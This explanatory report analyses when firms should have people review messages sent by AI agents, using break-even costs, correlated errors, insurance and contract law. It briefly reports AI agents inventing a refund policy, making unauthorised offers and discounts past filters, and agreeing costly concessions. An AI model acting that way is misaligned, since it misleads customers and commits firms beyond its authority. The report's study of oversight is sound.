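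Pointing reviewers to a specific problem may matter more than the order in which they review cases. Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, which covers the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states whose SNAP payment error rate is 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves, which could cost some of them hundreds of millions of dollars a year. States can avoid this by having experienced staff check cases before paying.

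The simulation compared risk scores, which identify cases likely to be wrong, with AI flags, which show what might be wrong in each case. Of 27 jurisdictions at or above the threshold, risk scores alone brought 25 below it, AI flags alone 19, and the two together 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time.

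Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer without a flag takes ten minutes to check one part of a case and corrects the errors there half the time. With a flag, the reviewer takes five minutes and succeeds 80% of the time. That alone makes a minute spent on a real error about three times as productive. Nobody has measured these rates for SNAP. The combination still remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, including the AI's detection rate and the quality of the risk scores.

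AI flags failed in Massachusetts because the simulated AI could not detect income that the applicant never reported, although it could compare a payslip with the amount a caseworker had entered. Similarly, an AI that reviews email can compare a quote with the price list, but it can't detect a discount that a salesperson promised by phone and never wrote down.

### Estimating the two rates from a firm's own messages

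A firm can estimate its own error and catch rates by having two people separately check the same random sample. Suppose they read 1,000 messages. The first reviewer finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 12 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 15, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. The second found 12 of the first's 20, which suggests 60%. If 20 errors are 80% of the total, the sample contains about 25, for an error rate of 2.5%. The two lists together contain 23, so about two errors got past both reviewers.

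The method assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. In practice, both will find the obvious errors and may overlook the same missing condition, so the true error rate is probably higher than the estimate and the true catch rates lower. The firm can get a second estimate of the catch rate by slipping a few drafts with known errors into the normal queue and blocking them from being sent. Such drafts should be rare, because reviewers who see an error every few minutes will look harder than usual.

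## Why firms accept different error rates

Two firms could measure their agents' error rates and their reviewers' catch rates perfectly and still choose to check different messages. An error may cost one firm more than the other, or one firm may be less able to survive a bad month. Their managers may also respond differently to the same risk.

### Comparing the cases

The figures for fee letters below are assumptions from an earlier example. The rest of the table draws on the cases themselves.

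| Messages | Cost of one error | Volume | Can the firm undo it? | Who notices | Who gets the blame | What the law or regulator demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's refund advice | C$812 plus staff time in the one known case | Probably high | Not once the customer has paid | The customer | The airline | Reasonable care |
| Cursor's support emails | A refund and lost subscriptions | Probably high | Partly, with a quick correction | Customers, in public | The company | No specific duty to review |
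| A bank's letters about fees | About $30 | 500,000 a year | Yes, with a refund | The customer, if anyone | The bank | Little, for losses this small |
| A bank's largest transfers | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars | Low | Only if the recipient or a court agrees | Staff who compare balances | The bank and its managers | Capital to cover large losses |
| Brokers' retail communications | Up to a customer's savings | About 59,000 filings a year across the industry | Only for future readers | FINRA, or customers who lose money | The firm and its supervisors | In most cases, a supervisor's approval before use |
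| Law firms' court filings | A fine, often around $3,000, and sometimes the case | Low | Partly, with a prompt correction | The other side's lawyers | The lawyer who signed | Responsibility for every citation |
| Walmart's small supplier deals | A slightly worse price, within set limits | Over 2,000 suppliers | At the next negotiation | Often nobody | Rarely anyone | Ordinary contract law |

The break-even rule explains most of these differences. A law firm that looks up every citation has far more to lose from each error than a bank that posts fee letters unread, even if both care equally about money. Sending more messages doesn't change the break-even rate, but it makes it harder to find enough staff to review them all.

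A firm loses less from an error it can undo. Citigroup reversed its $81 trillion credit within hours at almost no cost, but needed more than two years and an appeal to end the dispute over the Revlon payment. It also matters who notices an error, partly because this determines what a firm knows about its own losses. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to report a false citation, but no supplier will tell Walmart that it would have accepted a lower price. Walmart may therefore be accepting more errors than its managers realise.

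FINRA makes brokers approve most retail communications in advance, so their current practice is weak evidence of their attitude to risk. If FINRA adopts its proposal, similar brokers will be free to make different choices.

Comparing Walmart with Maersk comes closest to testing whether firms differ in their attitudes to error. Both use Pactum's negotiating software, but a person approves the final agreement at Maersk, while Walmart lets the software complete some routine restocking agreements without that approval. Even this difference could reflect the firms' circumstances, since a shipping contract may be worth much more than an order for a low-margin product. Showing that two firms differ in attitude would require evidence that they face the same losses, error rates and review costs, and none of these firms publishes enough to tell.

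### Errors that happen together

Firms with the same average losses can also differ in their circumstances. If an agent sends 10,000 messages a month with an error rate of 0.1%, and each error loses the firm $5,000, a $4 check that catches 80% of errors breaks even. Checking every message costs $40,000 a month and prevents an average of $40,000 in losses, so the average gives the firm no reason to prefer checking everything over checking nothing.

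If the errors are independent, the firm can expect about ten a month, costing $50,000 in total, with a standard deviation of about $16,000. In about 96% of months the loss will be between $20,000 and $80,000, a range the finance department can plan for.

Now suppose the agent makes no errors in 999 months out of 1,000, but in the remaining month a shared fault, such as a wrong instruction, spoils all 10,000 messages. The average loss is still $50,000 a month, but the firm loses $50 million in the month the fault occurs. Over ten years, the firm has an 11% chance of at least one such month.

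Even a weak connection between errors widens the range of losses. For *n* messages, the standard deviation of the total loss is

L × √(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between errors in any two messages. At a correlation of zero, this gives the $16,000 above. At 0.01, it gives about $159,000, ten times as much, because each message has 9,999 others that it can go wrong with. At 1, when all the messages are right or all are wrong, it gives about $1.6 million.

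If a firm uses one model for every message, its errors are likely to be connected, because every customer who asks about the same refund rule may get the same wrong answer.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how closely copies of a model agree in their mistakes. They had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70)). Using 40 copies did not help. One cause was a training step that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer evaluators prefer. In another family of small models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

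A firm can't put 0.70 into the formula for its monthly losses, because the copies answered the same question, while most of a firm's messages differ. The questions also concerned popular misconceptions, which may have made the copies' errors more alike. But the finding applies when customers ask the same question, and when a firm uses one copy of a model to check another.

Buying the second model from a different company helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations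 of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

Such figures don't prove that the models share a flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will also tend to fail together if some questions are harder than others. The cause matters to researchers, but less to a firm that wants a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because errors get through when both models fail on the same hard messages.

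Reviewing a sample of messages can limit the damage from a shared fault. Checking one message in 100 as the agent sends them costs about $400 a month. In the bad month, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors would on average discover the fault after 125 messages, and it would have cost $625,000 instead of $50 million. This works only if the reviewer knows the right answer. A reviewer using the same outdated price list as the agent could read all 10,000 messages without noticing the fault.

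### Why a small firm may refuse what a large one accepts

Losing $50 million in a month would bankrupt many small firms, so it may be sensible for them to pay for review at an error rate that a large competitor accepts.

When losses are smaller and independent, there is a good argument that firms should consider only the average outcome. *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake* (Rabin and Bazerman, 2019) gives the example of a coin toss that the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, who would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused one toss but said he would accept 100, over which the chance of losing any money is only about 1 in 700. The paper argues that because a firm makes thousands of such decisions, it should take each favourable bet even if its lawyers object.

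They make exceptions for losses that threaten the firm's existence and for risks that are highly correlated. They write that 100 bets on the same coin flip "add up to a huge risk". Their advice therefore supports letting an agent send low-stakes, unrelated messages unreviewed, but not when one bad instruction could ruin every message.

A loss can also do lasting harm without bankrupting a firm. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1993) observe in *Risk Management* that money from outside investors and lenders usually costs a firm more than money it has earned itself. Lenders worry about firms that already have large debts, and investors often suspect that a firm selling new shares thinks they are overpriced. A firm that loses cash may abandon a good investment because it can't raise the money at a reasonable cost, so protecting its cash is worth something even if the protection saves no money on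 average.

Their plain-language version, *A Framework for Risk Management* (1994), uses an invented company called Omega Drug. Omega wants to spend $200 million on research, but it can't borrow and doesn't want to sell shares. Depending on exchange rates, it will have $100 million, $200 million or $300 million in cash, each equally likely. Without protection, it can spend only $100 million on research in the bad case. The missing $100 million would have produced future cash worth $130 million today. A currency contract can move $100 million from the good case to the bad one. Omega then gains $130 million in the bad case and loses $100 million in the good one, an average gain of $10 million across the three cases.

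The same reasoning applies to an agent's errors. A toy wholesaler might need $1 million to buy Christmas stock that it would sell for $1.3 million. If the agent's errors use up that money in October and no bank will lend more, they cost the wholesaler $1.3 million. A large chain with spare cash would lose only $1 million. If every error cost the wholesaler 30% more in this way, a break-even rate of 0.1% would fall to about 0.077%. Managers at both firms would be applying the same rule, but the wholesaler's might look more timid because each error would cost their firm more.

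The effect is probably smaller in practice, since most firms can borrow some money. Froot and colleagues cite an estimate that firms cut investment by about 35 cents for each dollar their cash flow falls.

Limited liability can instead lead small firms to accept more errors. Shareholders in a limited company can usually lose only the money they put in. If a firm worth $500,000 has the month with $50 million in losses, its owners lose $500,000, and its customers and creditors bear the rest. With one such month in 1,000, the owners lose an average of $500 a month, compared with $50,000 for a firm that could pay in full. Owners who thought only of their own money would refuse a safeguard that cost $1,000 a month, even if it was certain to prevent the disaster.

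Many owners have stronger reasons to be careful. Their savings and livelihood may depend on the firm, and a bank may have required them to guarantee its loans personally. Limited liability seems most likely to encourage recklessness in a new firm whose owners have invested little and could easily start another. Customers of such a firm can't assume that fear of bankruptcy will make it check its agent's messages.

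### How managers judge the same risk

Two firms with the same potential losses and resources may still accept different error rates, because their managers may not base decisions on average losses. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) reviewed studies of how executives think about risk. They concluded that managers are quite insensitive to probability estimates and that their decisions depend heavily on which performance targets they are focusing on. Managers also distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, Shapira's later research found that executives imagine scenarios instead of estimating probabilities and care a great deal about avoiding especially dangerous outcomes.

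A manager who thinks this way will treat a one-in-1,000 disaster and a one-in-100,000 disaster much alike, although the first should justify 100 times as much spending on prevention. Managers' targets could matter just as much. A head of customer service whose target is to answer within two minutes may accept an agent's errors because review would cause delays, while a head of compliance whose target is no breaches may want a person to read the same replies.

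Kahneman and Lovallo, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attribute managers' excessive caution to their habit of treating each problem as unique, and their overly optimistic forecasts to relying on their own plans while neglecting past statistics. A manager could make both mistakes about the same agent. They might insist on reading every quote because one could go badly wrong, yet expect the agent to make no errors because it did well in a demonstration.

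Rabin and Bazerman observe that legal departments tend to avoid risk while salespeople seek it, and that this inconsistency wastes money. For example, a firm's lawyers might insist on $4 checks that prevent an average loss of $1 per message, while its sales team refuses $4 checks that would prevent an average loss of $8. If the firm moved 1,000 checks from legal to sales, it would spend the same on review and reduce its expected losses by $7,000. The firm can use the break-even rule to find and correct this mistake, whatever its general attitude to risk.

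### Passing the loss to an insurer or a vendor

A firm might accept more errors if someone else, such as an insurer, would pay for them. Insurance suits a rare $50 million loss better than routine losses of $50,000 a month, which the firm can pay itself. According to Rabin and Bazerman, about 20% of extended-warranty premiums go to paying customers' claims. At that ratio, insuring the routine losses would cost $250,000 a month.

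But cover for AI errors has become less certain. Many older liability policies don't mention AI and so may cover its errors by default. In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard wording for insurers, introduced three exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusions let insurers remove cover for various combinations of bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the exclusions but did not know in July how many insurers were adopting them.

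These exclusions would make little difference to a firm whose agent sends a wrong quote, because a wrong quote rarely injures anyone or damages property. An exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 matters more. It is for errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, and policies for directors and fiduciaries. It excludes creating or distributing communications using AI, which seems to include nearly everything an agent sends.

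Some insurers, by contrast, are excluding AI risks. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers whose policies did not mention AI are now adding either explicit cover or, more commonly, exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects most types of policy to gain some form of AI exclusion soon, but thinks some insurers may cover AI risks for an extra premium. Judges have not yet interpreted these exclusions in a leading case, so a firm should ask its insurer in writing whether a wrong message from an agent is covered.

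Lam argues that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. Insurers also have good reason to worry about errors that affect many firms at once. An insurer could cover 1,000 firms that each have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $50 million in a given month, as long as the losses came at different times. It would pay about $50 million in an average month. But if all 1,000 firms used the same model and a faulty update spoiled their messages at the same time, the insurer would owe $50 billion.

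The model's vendor would probably pay very little. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) explains that suppliers typically sell such software "as is", exclude lost profits and indirect losses, and limit their total liability to the fees the customer has paid. They may promise to cover copyright claims, but they seldom promise to cover claims from customers whom an agent misled. A firm that paid $36,000 in fees could recover at most that much of a $50 million loss, or less than 0.1%.

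A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit on the vendor's liability, along with access to the agent's logs and the right to suspend it. A small firm buying a standard product usually can't, so it is less able to pass a large loss on to the vendor. It is also less able to absorb the loss itself, and so has another reason to keep a person involved.

### What firms report about human review

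Surveys suggest that most firms that use AI have people check at least some of what it produces. The best official figures come from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses conducted for DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, between February and May 2025. Of the 700 that used AI, 67% reported significant human input or checking, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none.

Among both the largest and the smallest firms, 87% did at least some checking, compared with 77% of mid-sized firms. The share reached 91% in business services and administration. Theories based on size alone don't predict this pattern. Mid-sized firms may have too many messages for the owner to read and too few compliance staff to check them instead. The survey can't confirm this, and chance could explain part of the gap because the groups are small.

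We can't tell from these answers how many firms approve an agent's messages before sending them. The interviewers asked about "input or checking" of AI output in general, and only 7% of the AI users had agents. In longer interviews, few businesses described a specific procedure, such as a checklist. The employee who had used the AI was usually responsible for checking the result. One large business said that it used ChatGPT for time-saving tasks and that no oversight was required.

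AI use has spread since then. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 35% of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. The ONS does not appear to have published figures on human approval. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of firms using AI used it only to help with existing tasks, not to replace them or create new ones. An employee who uses AI for help with an email presumably reads it before sending it, though some won't.

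The most useful central bank figures on the financial sector are from 2024, before most firms had agents. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms used AI. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, the 118 firms surveyed said 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The UK government says the two regulators have been updating the survey.

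A newer industry survey gives a much higher figure than the Bank of England's 2%, but it counts firms, whereas the Bank counted uses. According to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. A bank that let one agent reset passwords without approval could count towards the 93% even if people approved everything its other agents did.

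Workers also describe less checking than managers do. In a survey of just over 1,000 employed Americans by Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it (Trade and Industry Development, *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, 2026). This is weaker evidence than the DSIT survey, and it comes from a different country. But DSIT's interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, and that person may not know how carefully colleagues read their drafts. A firm's policy may therefore be stricter than its practice.

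### Avoiding blame or protecting trust

Some near-zero targets probably exist to protect managers. Rabin and Bazerman recall the saying "No one was ever fired for buying an IBM computer", from when IBM dominated the market. A manager who bought a cheaper brand risked punishment if it failed, but nobody punished a manager for paying IBM too much. Managers may keep review for the same reason. If an agent sends 10,000 routine replies a month with a 1% error rate and a loss of $50 per error, sending them unreviewed costs $5,000, while reviewing them costs $41,000, including losses from errors that reviewers miss. A manager who ends review saves the firm $36,000 a month, but may get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame for one embarrassing reply.

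Shareholders would usually prefer the saving. Most own shares in many companies, so one company's modest loss barely affects them, but a manager depends on a single job. Rabin and Bazerman therefore advise firms to reward decisions that were sensible on average, even when they turn out badly.

Defenders of near-zero targets can answer that the $50 leaves out trust. Some of Cursor's customers cancelled within three hours of learning about an invented policy, and Deming thought the cost of losing dissatisfied customers was impossible to estimate. A manager who refuses to put a dollar figure on trust may be protecting something valuable that the accounts don't show.

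The break-even rule can show how much lost trust would have to cost a firm to justify reviewing every message, though it can't measure the actual loss. If a check costs $4, reviewers catch 80% of errors, and 1% of messages contain an error, reviewing everything makes sense only if an error costs at least $500. If the direct cost is $50, lost trust must account for at least another $450. For a shop that earns $200 in total from a typical customer and loses one customer for every ten errors, lost trust costs about $20 per error. Unless the shop has good reason to fear much wider publicity, its near-zero error target looks like a miscalculation or an attempt to avoid blame.

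The same test can support a law firm's caution. Reading all 40 decisions cited in a brief costs about $3,000. If 3% of briefs contain a serious error that only a full reading would find, the reading pays for itself when such an error costs the firm at least $100,000. An error that creates a 10% chance of losing a client who brings in $1 million has an expected cost of that amount.

A near-zero error target is easiest to justify when one visible error makes people doubt everything else, as an invented citation does. A wrong delivery estimate from a shop is less likely to make customers think its products are bad.

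A firm's records can also suggest whether it cares more about showing that it followed the rules or about protecting its customers' trust. Signatures and training certificates help managers show that they followed the rules, even if nobody checked the messages well. A firm that mainly wants to protect its customers' trust has reason to find out how many errors its reviewers miss.

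## Which messages an agent can send without review

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 messages a month for a firm and makes a costly error in 1% of them. Checking a message costs $4 and catches 80% of errors. Most messages are routine updates, such as delivery notices, but some are quotes, and a few change or end a contract.

| Kind of message | Messages a month | Loss per error | Monthly cost without review | Monthly cost with review |
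|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine updates | 9,000 | $50 | $4,500 | $36,900 |
| Quotes and order confirmations | 900 | $5,000 | $45,000 | $12,600 |
| Changes of terms, settlements and termination notices | 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $100,400 |
| All messages | 10,000 | | $549,500 | $149,900 |

The cheapest policy, at $117,500 a month, is to review only the two costlier kinds of message. Compared with reviewing everything, the firm accepts 72 more errors a month that cost $50 each, and saves 750 hours of reading.

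Rules that ignore the loss per error cost more. *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, by Reeve and Behrens of the consultancy Oliver Wyman, argues that for most business processes, anything less than 99% reliability means checking every output. Under that rule, if the reliability of this firm's agent fell to 98%, the firm would spend $37,800 a month checking routine updates to avoid losing $9,000. The rule also gives no reason to check settlement offers from an agent that is right 99.5% of the time, though errors in those offers would still cost $250,000 a month.

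OpenAI has instead based human review on the type of action. The *Operator System Card* describes prompts for users to confirm critical actions before the agent takes them, which are there partly because some mistakes are hard to reverse. Its 2025 ChatGPT agent required users to actively supervise it when it sent email, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent*. This makes sense for OpenAI, which can't know what a user's emails are worth, but a firm that knows what its own emails are worth can be more selective about which ones it reviews.

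Under its published *Accuracy Tolerance Principle*, the legal technology firm Nextpoint considers what would happen if an output were wrong 2–5% of the time. It lets AI summarise transcripts because people verify the summaries before citing them. It requires conventional software for billing and for numbering the pages of legal documents, where a mistake could enter the records unnoticed. Firms can improve the calculation by considering whether anyone will notice an error in time, because an error that a customer reports the same day usually costs less than one that continues for a year.

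### A second reviewer for the costliest messages

Even with review, the 100 most costly messages account for $100,400 of the firm's $117,500. Nearly all of that comes from the one error in five that the reviewer misses. If a second reviewer catches 80% of the missed errors, the cost of these messages falls to $20,800, of which $800 is for checking each message twice and $20,000 is from the remaining errors.

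The gain from a second reviewer shrinks if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If the second catches 40% of the errors the first missed, the cost is $60,800. If the second catches none of them, as happened with Citibank's Revlon payment, the firm pays $100,800, which is $400 more than with one reviewer. To make the checks more independent, the firm could have the second reviewer read the contract and the customer's request and write down what the reply should say before looking at the draft.

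Five minutes is probably too little time to check a settlement offer. But review prevents an average loss of $4,000 on each of these messages, far more than the $300 cost of an hour of a lawyer's time. With two independent reviewers, the firm would still make one $500,000 error about every two years. If it couldn't survive that, it would need to limit the damage an error can do as well as check more carefully.

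### How a firm can know its error rate

These calculations assume that the firm knows its agent's error rate. It can count the corrections to the messages it reviews if it keeps the original drafts. An employee has to read a random sample of the other messages after the agent sends them, because the firm would miss too many errors if it relied on complaints alone.

If the error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen messages are all correct is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, which is why n error-free messages can show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/n. The table shows how long this firm would take to collect enough error-free messages of each kind to establish that the kind's error rate is below break-even.

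| Kind of message | Break-even error rate | Clean messages needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine updates | 10% | 30 | Less than a day |
| Quotes and order confirmations | 0.1% | 3,000 | Over three months |
| Changes of terms, settlements and termination notices | 0.001% | 300,000 | 250 years |

A pilot therefore can't show that an agent's error rate on rare messages is near zero. If the firm found no errors in 300 termination notices and settlements over three months, it could rule out only error rates above 1%. At a 1% error rate, sending these messages without review would cost the firm $500,000 a month.

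Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that researchers should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. Similarly, if an auditor catches only 80% of errors, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n, and the firm needs 3,750 apparently clean quotes instead of 3,000 to reach the same bound.

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. A good agent can also fail the test. If its true error rate on quotes were 0.05%, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of writing 3,000 in a row without an error.

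Firms can collect evidence much more easily where errors cost little. If the firm audits 300 routine updates a month, at a cost of $1,200, and finds three errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2.6%. That is far below the 10% at which review would be worth its cost, so the firm could audit fewer updates. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces UK consumer law, seems to accept this kind of checking. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) calls for a "human in the loop", but the examples describe someone with appropriate experience regularly reviewing the agent's exchanges, not approving each one.

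In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026), who founded the company that sells the AI sales agent Javo, describes a trial of the agent on 100 websites. The company tolerated unsupported claims in up to 1% of Javo's messages, but no unauthorised offers. It would pause Javo on any site where more than 0.1% of conversations contained such an offer. Auditors found none in a sample of 2,000 conversations. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, which is above the company's threshold for a pause. About 452,000 visitors talked to Javo, so a rate of 0.15% would mean roughly 680 unauthorised offers.

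*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate rarer failures from fewer tests. Developers often train a model further to make a particular failure less common. The researchers reverse that change and exaggerate it until the failure is common enough to count, then calculate back to the rate in the original model. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they estimated rates as low as 0.001%. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates they measured directly.

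The method needs the probabilities that both versions of the model assign to every possible next word, which a firm renting a commercial model usually can't get. It also covers only one failure, which the tester must define beforehand. It might show how often an agent leaves out a particular warranty exclusion, but not how often its settlement offers are wrong in a way nobody anticipated.

A clean record is also weak evidence about conditions the firm didn't audit. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. In one example, an agent fails all 40 tests, ten at each of four steps. If every later failure sends it back to the start, the record can support an upper limit of 1% on its chance of finishing within 185 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same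 record supports that limit for only ten attempts. A customer who keeps asking for concessions in one email thread, and keeps each one, is more like the second case. A pilot that tested single replies would underestimate what such a customer could obtain.

### Leaving the deal open until a person confirms it

A firm can reduce the loss per error by stating in its quotes that no contract exists until a named manager confirms the order in writing. The manager can then correct a wrong price before the firm has to honour it. The correction may annoy the customer, but that usually costs less than supplying goods at the wrong price. Review also costs less, because a person checks only the quotes that customers accept. If they accept a third of the 900 quotes, checking the 300 orders costs $1,200 instead of the $3,600 it would cost to check every quote.

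In England, the usual wording is "subject to contract", which makes clear that the parties haven't yet reached a binding agreement. Mentioning a later contract gives much weaker protection, as the sports streaming company DAZN found. In February 2025 Coupang, a Korean online retailer, emailed DAZN an offer of $1.7 million for rights to show football's Club World Cup in South Korea. A DAZN employee replied on 3 March that "we will accept Coupang Play's offer" and that DAZN would start drafting the contract. The next day DAZN told Coupang that it had received an offer of $3.5 million.

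In *DAZN Limited v Coupang Corp* (Popplewell, 2025), the Court of Appeal rejected DAZN's argument that nothing bound it until both sides signed a formal agreement. The companies had already agreed all the terms they considered essential, and neither had written "subject to contract" or anything equivalent, although DAZN had used such wording in drafts with other parties. People wrote these emails, but an agent could easily write the same friendly sentence saying that a draft would follow.

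Quoting a price "subject to written confirmation" may not be enough to avoid a contract, because courts consider everything the parties said and did, including after the supposed agreement. A firm that uses this wording and then ships the goods will struggle to deny that it had a contract. The wording also fails if an agent sends the confirmations automatically, because confirming a mistaken quote completes the contract at the wrong price. Ordinary software should add the clause to every quote, because the agent might leave it out.

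A confirmation clause doesn't help in a termination notice, which takes effect without the other side's agreement. A notice that still needs confirmation probably doesn't end the contract, and the firm may miss the deadline for giving notice.

The clause also doesn't fully protect a firm that gives false information about a customer's rights. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, has drafted a view of how English law applies to such statements by chatbots. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which summarises the draft, a negligent misrepresentation claim will probably depend on whether someone assumed responsibility for the statement and whether the customer reasonably relied on it. A prominent warning that an employee must confirm any refund could make both harder to prove. But the CMA requires firms to answer accurately about prices and rights, whether a person or an agent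 writes the answer, and firms that breach consumer law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

### Holding messages before they leave

A message generally has no legal effect while it is in the firm's outbox. Once the message arrives, the firm can usually withdraw an offer the customer hasn't accepted, but it can't withdraw an acceptance. Delayed sending is therefore most valuable for acceptances.

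If DAZN had held its acceptance email for two days, it would have known about the higher bid before the email went out. It might still have been bound to the deal, though, because a director had already told Coupang by WhatsApp that the "deal is confirmed". A firm that delays an agent's emails should make sure its salespeople and chat agents don't confirm the same deals in the meantime.

Delaying messages helps catch errors only if the firm uses the time to check them. This firm writes about 40 quotes each working day. If it held them until the evening, a program could compare them with the previous day's. If the average discount had jumped from 5% to 15%, an employee could stop the whole batch. The comparison would probably miss a single wrong quote, but it could prevent the much larger loss from a fault that affects many quotes. Customers won't wait until evening for a chat reply, though,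 and a held acceptance or termination notice may arrive too late to be valid.

### Templates and value caps

A fixed template fills in prices, dates and quantities from the firm's records, so the agent writes only the surrounding text. This lowers the error rate, and it lowers the average loss per error if it removes the most expensive errors. Suppose that six of the nine monthly errors in quotes are wrong prices or dates costing $7,000 each, and the other three cost $1,000 each. If templates prevent the first six, the remaining errors cost $3,000 a month. Reviewing every quote would then cost $4,200, more than the errors themselves, so the firm could send quotes unreviewed.

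*How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) recommends a similar division of labour for contract review. A language model extracts the important clauses, fixed rules compare them with the firm's policy, and a lawyer signs off before anything reaches the client. The firm also decides in advance what happens when the model is uncertain or fails.

Templates also reduce how much testing a firm needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers software for which formal reasoning has ruled out failure in all but a small share of cases. If that share is 1%, keeping the overall failure rate below 0.001% requires a rate below 0.1% in the remaining cases. The tester then needs 3,000 tests of those cases without a failure, instead of 300,000 tests of all cases. Many order confirmations are standard enough for this approach, unlike most settlement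 letters.

A price from a template legally binds the firm as much as one the agent wrote, even if it comes from an outdated price list. The agent can also contradict the template by adding a sentence that offers 10% off. In Tannenbaum's trial, a filter checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them, using data from each site that could be up to a day old. Auditors still found three unauthorised offers by the comparison agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, and the company had to pause agents on two sites over unauthorised discounts.

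A value cap limits how much money an agent can commit the firm to, and software should enforce it. If a message over the cap still goes out, the firm may not be able to rely in court on a cap the customer never saw. DAZN argued at trial that the employee who accepted Coupang's offer had no authority to do so, and lost. A firm can strengthen its position by printing the cap on every quote, for example "Orders above $10,000 need the sales director's signature." But a customer may split a $50,000 order into five orders of $10,000, and a cap wouldn't have stopped Claudius's onion contract.

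### When a routine thread becomes a contract change

Sorting messages by the loss an error could cause works only if the firm puts them in the right group. Suppose a customer asks when a delivery will arrive, and the agent promises Friday. The customer replies that they will take 10% off the invoice if it comes any later, and the agent agrees. That last reply changes the terms of the sale, but a firm that classified the thread only at the start, as a routine update, would send it without review.

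Errors in sorting can be as expensive as errors in the messages. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that decides when to pass customers to a person. It passed on just over 90% of the cases that needed a person, a measure called recall. If this firm's sorting missed 10 of the 100 costliest messages, those 10 would cost it $50,000 a month on average. With two independent reviewers for the other 90, the total monthly cost would be $68,720 instead of $20,800.

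The firm should therefore send doubtful cases to a person. An unnecessary check of a routine update wastes $3.60 on average, while a check of a contract change saves almost $4,000. Review is worthwhile if a message has even a 1 in 1,100 chance of changing a contract.

At Alibaba, people took over many customer service chats that the company had first classified as standard enough for AI. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an experiment from August 2024 in which the company's agent handled 11,069 such chats. Only 35% finished without a person taking over. Software escalated 44.1% because the problem was beyond the agent's abilities and 8.6% because the customer was frustrated or sceptical. Human supervisors stepped in first in the remaining 12.3%.

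Newer agents would presumably finish more chats alone, but the timing of handovers still matters. When software escalated a technical problem, customers were about as satisfied as those served by people throughout. When it escalated only after the customer became frustrated, ratings fell by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and more customers had to contact the company again. A firm should check before each reply whether the thread now needs review, because a reviewer can stop a concession only before the agent makes it.

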